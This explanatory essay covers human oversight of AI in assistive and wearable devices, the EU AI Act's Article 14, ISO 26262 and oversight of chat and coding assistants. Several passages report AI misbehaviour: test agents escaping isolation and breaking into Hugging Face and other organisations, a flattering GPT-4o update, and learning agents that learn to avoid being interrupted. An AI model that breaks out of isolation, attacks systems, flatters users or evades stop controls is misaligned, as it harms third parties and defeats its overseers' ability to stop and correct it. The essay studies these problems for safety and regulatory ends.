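According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), blind users check AI image descriptions by using their other senses, taking another photo from a different angle or comparing several apps, and they often ask a sighted person when the stakes are high. But *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment with cans, crisp packets and other food items, many of which probably felt alike, in which blind participants caught only half of the recognition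 errors, even after repeated attempts.

Comparing apps is less reliable than it seems, because different apps may rely on similar models and make the same mistake. If two apps each gave wrong answers 22 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only about 5 per cent of the time, but shared mistakes would raise that figure. All these checks also take time, which a person usually has when sorting medicines but not when halfway across a road.

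Blind people can do some of the checking before they leave home. *StreetReaderAI* (2025) lets them explore street images and ask an AI about them, and its users preferred asking questions to listening to ready-made descriptions. They can find out whether a junction seems to have a crossing, then check with someone who knows the place. But the images may be out of date, and they can't show whether a car is coming.

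The gain in independence is considerable. People in the diary study used the app to check whether food was cooked, prepare to move house and keep watch on a guide dog. A professional remote assistant can cost $65 a month, according to Chang and colleagues, and volunteers are not always available.

*Multimodal Perception System for Real Open Environment* (2024) tested an assistive system on a 10-metre crossing with staged pedestrians and cyclists. A participant with only a white cane could not cross independently. Five people using the system crossed within a 60-second green light in 17 of 25 attempts. Their average times ranged from 42 to 56 seconds, which is longer than many real green lights last, while a sighted person took about 10 seconds.

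If an AI wrongly tells someone to cross a road, they may die, whereas wrongly telling them to wait delays them by a minute. An assistant could therefore describe the crossing and warn of danger but never say that it is safe to cross. The person would decide using an audible signal, the sound of traffic or a human helper. Chang's participants already used ChatGPT to supplement their mobility skills rather than replace them.

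### Taking the device off

Removing a headset is one of the simplest forms of local interruption. It needs no network, and the software can't block it. But it takes a free hand and a second or two, which may be too long for someone already stepping into the road.

Cheng and colleagues propose an "escape to reality", a command that reliably turns off everything virtual. On see-through glasses, this immediately gives the wearer an unaltered view, but on a passthrough headset it leaves the camera picture, which may be frozen or false. A visor that flips up by hand would be better because it uncovers the eyes even if the software has crashed. Two of Cheng's participants instinctively tried to swat the virtual box away. A headset could treat that gesture as a request to remove the object, but this would also depend on the software.

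Blind users need a way to interrupt the device other than taking the glasses off, which removes the description without giving them a view to return to. Muting the speech lets them hear the traffic again, but they have to find the mute button by touch. Chang's participants used a clip-on guide on the phone to locate it. A raised button that always silences the device would meet the definition of local interruption better than a spoken command, which works only if the AI recognizes it.

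Noticing that a headset should come off is much harder than taking it off. While a brain stimulator can impair a patient's judgement, a headset can show a false picture that leads even a wearer who is reasoning well to conclude that nothing is wrong. The device therefore has to detect some faults itself. If the cameras stop sending new pictures, the headset should black out the screen and sound a warning instead of holding the last image. Sudden darkness is frightening while walking, but it prompts the wearer to stop and lift the visor. This design fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

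That doesn't help when the cameras work and an app adds something false. Wang and colleagues suggest that the headset's operating system, not the app, should track where virtual content comes from. Wearers can also follow a fixed rule, such as always taking off a passthrough headset before crossing a road or using a sharp tool. The rule works even if they haven't noticed a problem. They should wait a moment before picking up the tool, because hand-eye coordination can adapt to the headset's cameras and remain slightly off after the headset is removed, according to research cited by Solbach and colleagues.

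## What the rules ask of these devices and of chat and coding assistants

A headset's owner can take it off before crossing a road, but only the manufacturer can give it a visor that flips up. Laws and technical standards can influence such design choices before anyone is in danger. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight, but it does not yet apply to any device. Under amendments made in July 2026, it is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028. It will not apply directly to cars.

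### What Article 14 offers a person with two seconds

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's copy of the amended text, *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do. The table applies each requirement to a driver who has two seconds between a warning and an impact, which may have been all the time the driver in Tongling had.

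| The overseer must be able to | Before the emergency | In the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | A driver who knows that the car may miss barriers can watch for roadworks | Too late to learn anything new |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | May persuade some drivers to leave it off | No use |
| Interpret its output correctly | Practice can teach what each warning means | Helps if the meaning is obvious at once |
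| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The driver can drive manually | A practised override may help, but nobody can reverse an impact |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | The driver can learn where the control is | Helps if the control is within reach and the car can still stop in time |

The five duties in Article 14 provide most of their benefit before an emergency. The duty to provide a stop comes closest to local interruption, and it rightly requires the system to halt in a safe state. But Article 14 does not set a response time or require the control to work without a network or the AI software. All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The manufacturer may build the measures into the system, leave some for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

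Under the Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital is a deployer, but a patient who wears an insulin pump at home is not. The manufacturer must still design the pump so that people can oversee it, but the detailed list suits trained staff better than a sleeping patient.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues criticise Article 14 in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) for treating very different kinds of oversight as one. They classify oversight by how much a person's answers can change the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine prepares the options and the person makes the final choice. In involved interaction, the two take turns, each building on the other's work. For these three types respectively, a route planner could offer a driver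 one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask a series of questions about times and stops.

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because the person can influence more of the result and see more of how the machine reached it. That makes sense for planning a route, but a person with two seconds to act can do little more than stop the machine. A device may therefore need involved interaction during setup and trivial monitoring once it is moving.

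### Which devices the Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions for AI in a product to count as high-risk. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the AI Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified what a safety component is, because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A carmaker therefore can't avoid the definition by selling lane assistance as a comfort feature. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate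 the final amendments, use this example, since a car that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision. They also count an output that comes too late as a possible malfunction.

The consequences of a high-risk classification depend on which section of the Act's list the product law is in. If the law is in Section A, the manufacturer must meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. If it is in Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the requirements have to come through the product's own rules. The table follows the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

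| Product | Product law | How Article 14 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump or brain stimulator that uses AI | Medical devices, Section A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Car with driver assistance | Vehicles, Section B | Not directly; the Commission has to take it into account in new vehicle rules |
| Powered exoskeleton for warehouse work | Usually machinery, moved to Section B in 2026 | Through new machinery requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
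| Consumer smart glasses | Usually radio equipment, Section A | Probably not at all, because manufacturers can usually assess their safety themselves |

An exoskeleton could therefore come directly under Article 14 in a rehabilitation clinic but under machinery law in a warehouse. The Commission must ensure that the new machinery requirements reflect the relevant requirements of the Act, a stronger instruction than the one for cars. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, legislators moved machinery under its own law to simplify the rules for machines with AI.

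The treatment of smart glasses is harder to defend. Glasses that describe a junction to a blind pedestrian can contribute to a fatal accident, yet they may fall outside the high-risk rules unless the manufacturer sells them as a medical device. They can meet the first condition, which depends on what happens if the AI fails, and still not meet the second, which depends on how the law already treats the product.

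Even for medical devices, Article 14 may apply less widely than the table suggests:

- The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An insulin pump with fixed thresholds may fall outside it, while one that learns from its user falls inside.
- Devices sold before August 2028 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that. A patient may keep an implant for many years.
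- Where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

High-risk uses on a separate list, such as sorting job applications, must comply from 2 December 2027, eight months before medical devices. This means a patient with seconds to cancel a dose will get the protection of Article 14 later than a recruiter with days to review a ranking. The legislators blamed the delays mainly on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

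### How an assumption about the driver changes a car's safety requirement

Carmakers already use a standard that rates the driver's chance of preventing an accident. ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles. Engineers consider each dangerous fault in each driving situation and rate three things:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
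- Exposure runs from E1, a very rare situation, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers or other people involved could avoid harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could.

Together the three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the system. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

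If a fault makes a lane-keeping system steer towards the next lane on a motorway, the severity is S3 and the exposure is E4, so the level depends only on how well the driver can control the car.

| Drivers assumed to correct the steering in time | Controllability | Total | Level | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | C1 | 8 | B | Below 1 in 10 million hours |
| 95% | C2 | 9 | C | Below 1 in 10 million hours |
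| 85% | C3 | 10 | D | Below 1 in 100 million hours |

If the manufacturer tests the fault on its own engineers, who are expecting it, 99 per cent may react in time, so it builds the system to level B. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year each could then have up to 30 such failures a year, and the manufacturer would expect about one accident every three years. But if only 85 per cent of ordinary drivers react in time, the same 30 failures cause four or five accidents a year. Level D would have allowed at most three failures a year, causing about one accident every two years.

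To justify a C1 rating with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of drivers can cope, a test needs about 299 drivers and no failures. If exactly 99 per cent of drivers could cope, the chance of all 299 succeeding would be about 5 per cent. At the same confidence level, twenty successes in a row show only that at least about 86 per cent can cope, which is too low even for C2. Few manufacturers could run the larger test for every fault, so a C1 rating is likely to rest on expert judgement.

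The standard's guidance on controllability assumes a driver who is trained, fit to drive and not tired. That assumption is reasonable for someone who is already steering, but research on vigilance gives little reason to make it about someone who has been watching a reliable machine for an hour. Boeing made a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would counter MCAS. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop medical devices is better here because it calls for test results when safety relies on the user.

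ISO 26262 covers faults, so it would not fully address a camera that works as designed but can't detect a barrier early enough. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limits. Engineers who use it also have to judge whether the driver could cope, so an optimistic assumption about the driver can cause the same problem.

### What applies to chat and coding assistants

Chat and coding assistants run on general-purpose AI models, and European law regulates the models more closely than what each assistant does. Since August 2025, companies that release new models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce serious risks, protect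 the models against theft and report serious incidents. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

| Measure | Chat and coding assistants | Devices on or around the body |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Law in the EU for the most powerful models; otherwise mostly company practice | Law for most medical devices and, in the EU, for cars |
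| Incident reporting | Law in the EU and California for the most powerful models | Law for medical devices and, in the US, for certain crashes with driver assistance |
| Limits on use | Mostly company practice, such as refusals and restricted access | Often part of the approved design, such as a maximum dose |
| Approval before an action | Company practice; users can often switch the prompts off | Usually impractical once the device is running |
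| A way to stop | Company practice | Varies by product; Article 14 will require it for some |

Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law requires a coding agent to ask before it deletes a file. Article 14 would apply to an assistant only in a high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants. The law therefore focuses on the worst things a model could do and leaves everyday oversight to the companies. Leaving it to them is defensible for an assistant that only writes text, but less so for one that can run commands and send data.

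The difference becomes harder to maintain when a general-purpose model controls a device, as in the muscle-stimulation suit that used GPT-4.1 to plan its wearer's movements. Under the amended Act, if someone else, such as a device manufacturer, turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company has to share documentation and known failure modes with them, unless it has clearly ruled out that use. The supervisor can also change, because the EU's AI Office supervises assistants that a company builds on its own model, but not AI in products covered by the listed product laws, such as medical devices.

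### The argument for separate standards

Supporters of separate standards argue that physical harm may be irreversible, that it may occur before anyone who is far away or needs time to think can review what the device is doing, and that the device may impair the person overseeing it. They conclude that users need a local way to interrupt the device, and that manufacturers should test it with the people who will rely on it.

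Chat and coding assistants can also cause irreversible harm, since a leaked file cannot be made secret again. Some device errors, such as an unneeded pulse from an epilepsy implant, usually do no lasting damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. Devices can kill more directly, which is a good reason for stricter standards, but there is good reason to apply such standards to powerful agents too.

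Some software can also cause harm before anyone reviews its actions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Two days was long enough for a person to stop the agents, so OpenAI needed earlier detection and better isolation more than a faster stop button. Some devices, meanwhile, act slowly, such as a brain stimulator that changes a patient's mood over weeks.

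The best reason to treat devices differently is that some can leave the person overseeing them unable to do so. An insulin overdose clouds the thinking of the person who should correct it, and a headset can hide a danger its wearer needs to see. Chat assistants can affect judgement too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. But a flattered user is still conscious and can ask someone else, so the effect is usually weaker and slower.

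These premises do not show that every device needs a stop within the user's reach. A wristband that miscounts steps can safely do without one. A sleeping patient, a person having a seizure or someone who is completely paralysed may be unable to use one. In some tasks, a person who intervenes may make things worse. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for specialists in medical regulation, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery. Keeping the surgeon out of moment-to-moment control may be safer, because the work requires speed and precision and the surgeon may not know enough about the robot's state to step in. People would instead monitor the robot's performance and review results across patients.

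*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses the term systemic oversight for work in which people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. This can prevent future accidents, but a device that relies on it also needs an automatic fallback because it can't help the current patient.

The requirement to test with real users is better justified than the requirement for a stop button, and it should apply to assistants too. A company that relies on approval prompts to make a coding agent safe should show that users still notice a harmful action after approving many harmless ones.

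### Rules based on time and reversibility

A rival proposal would set standards by how quickly harm can occur and whether anyone can undo it, whatever the product. This would put some software under stricter rules than some wearables:

| Action | Time to harm | Can someone undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses suggest a song | None likely | Yes | An ordinary off switch |
| A coding agent edits a file that has a saved earlier version | Minutes to days | Usually | Review afterwards |
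| A coding agent sends private data to another company | Seconds | No | Approval beforehand, with network limits outside the agent's control |
| An exoskeleton loses support in mid-step | Less than a second | No | Automatic support that a separate circuit controls |

These rules fit the evidence better than a division into devices and assistants. They would also credit manufacturers for slowing a device down or making its actions reversible. But time and reversibility don't reflect the overseer's condition. Two pumps may need equally urgent correction, yet one wearer may have a nurse nearby while the other is alone and asleep. A good standard would also account for whether the overseer can act when correction is needed.

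Another difficulty is predicting what the AI can do. Engineers can limit an insulin pump's delivery rate or a motor's force and calculate the worst case fairly well. A coding agent's abilities depend on the passwords, tools and network it can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so a regulator who believed this would have classified them as low-risk. Risk classifications for agents should assume that isolation might fail.

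Product law is therefore still useful, because manufacturers can learn from it before sale which body will inspect the device and what evidence that body needs. Regulators could keep these procedures but decide how strict the requirements are based on how quickly harm could occur, whether it could be reversed, and the overseer's state. The Act's test of whether a failure would endanger health is a step in that direction, but its second condition still excludes dangerous products that don't need an outside assessment.

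### Devices that learn from being stopped

A stop control can become less useful if the device learns to avoid situations where people use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it, even though its owner wants it to go out in good weather.

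The effect depends on how the robot learns. In reinforcement learning, a program estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and corrects the estimate after each step. Two common methods correct it towards different values:

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually chosen

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action available

The number γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Sarsa includes the low value of the action that an interruption forces on the program, so it assigns lower values to interrupted activities. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action the program could have taken.

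Suppose an exoskeleton is learning whether to walk at a normal or a slow pace. Continuing at a normal pace is worth 10 points, locking the joints after a stop is worth 2, and walking slowly is worth 7. As a precaution during the first weeks, a physiotherapist stops half the normal-pace walks and none of the slow ones. Leaving out immediate rewards and γ, Sarsa values the normal pace at (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and learns to walk slowly. Q-learning values the normal pace at 10 and keeps it.

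Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, meaning that interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they showed that a small change makes it so. The proof requires the program to keep trying its options, even in situations where people want to interrupt it, so the program obeys interruptions only with some probability, which rises slowly towards 1. A stop control for a device on or in the body has to work the first time, so this kind of learning should be done in simulation.

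The interruption must also change only the program's actions. If the designer deducts a point for each stop, or ends the task at a stop so that the program earns no more points, Q-learning will learn to avoid stops as well. If warnings lead users to override an insulin pump trained in this way, the pump might learn to warn them less often.

However, a device that ignores interruptions when it learns can miss useful corrections. If the physiotherapist stopped the exoskeleton because it was twisting the patient's knee, the device should learn from that. The button gives the same signal whatever the reason for pressing it, so people need a separate way to explain what was wrong. An emergency stop should halt the device without affecting its learning, and a clinician could later mark the movement as harmful. The same applies to a car whose driver brakes, since the driver may have seen a danger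 or just wanted to stop for coffee.

### When naming an overseer only moves the blame

Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human overseer can end up protecting the system instead of the public, by taking the blame while the faulty system stays in use. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They classify late notification and too little reaction time as failures of the process, not of the person.

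A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blaming the human overseer can be partly deserved and partly misplaced. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her correctly or predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

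The driver bore some responsibility, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and the NTSB also criticised the company's safety risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Only the driver was criminally charged, despite having the least power to change the system.

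Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman. The driver had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Despite the override, the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, for how it had designed and marketed the system, and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

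Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars that can legally drive themselves. It generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives until the time to respond to a takeover request runs out. Because the length of that time determines who is responsible, regulators should base it on tests with people who have been reading or watching films.

A new EU directive on product liability covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. If a defective pump injures a child whose parent slept through the alarm, the manufacturer can still owe the child full compensation.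 An adult user who slept through the same alarm might have to argue that they were not at fault.

The time condition suggests that it is unfair for a manufacturer to shift blame to a user by naming them as overseer if representative users could not have noticed the problem, understood it and acted in time. A manufacturer that makes this argument should have to show test results from people like that user, in the state they would have been in when they had to intervene.
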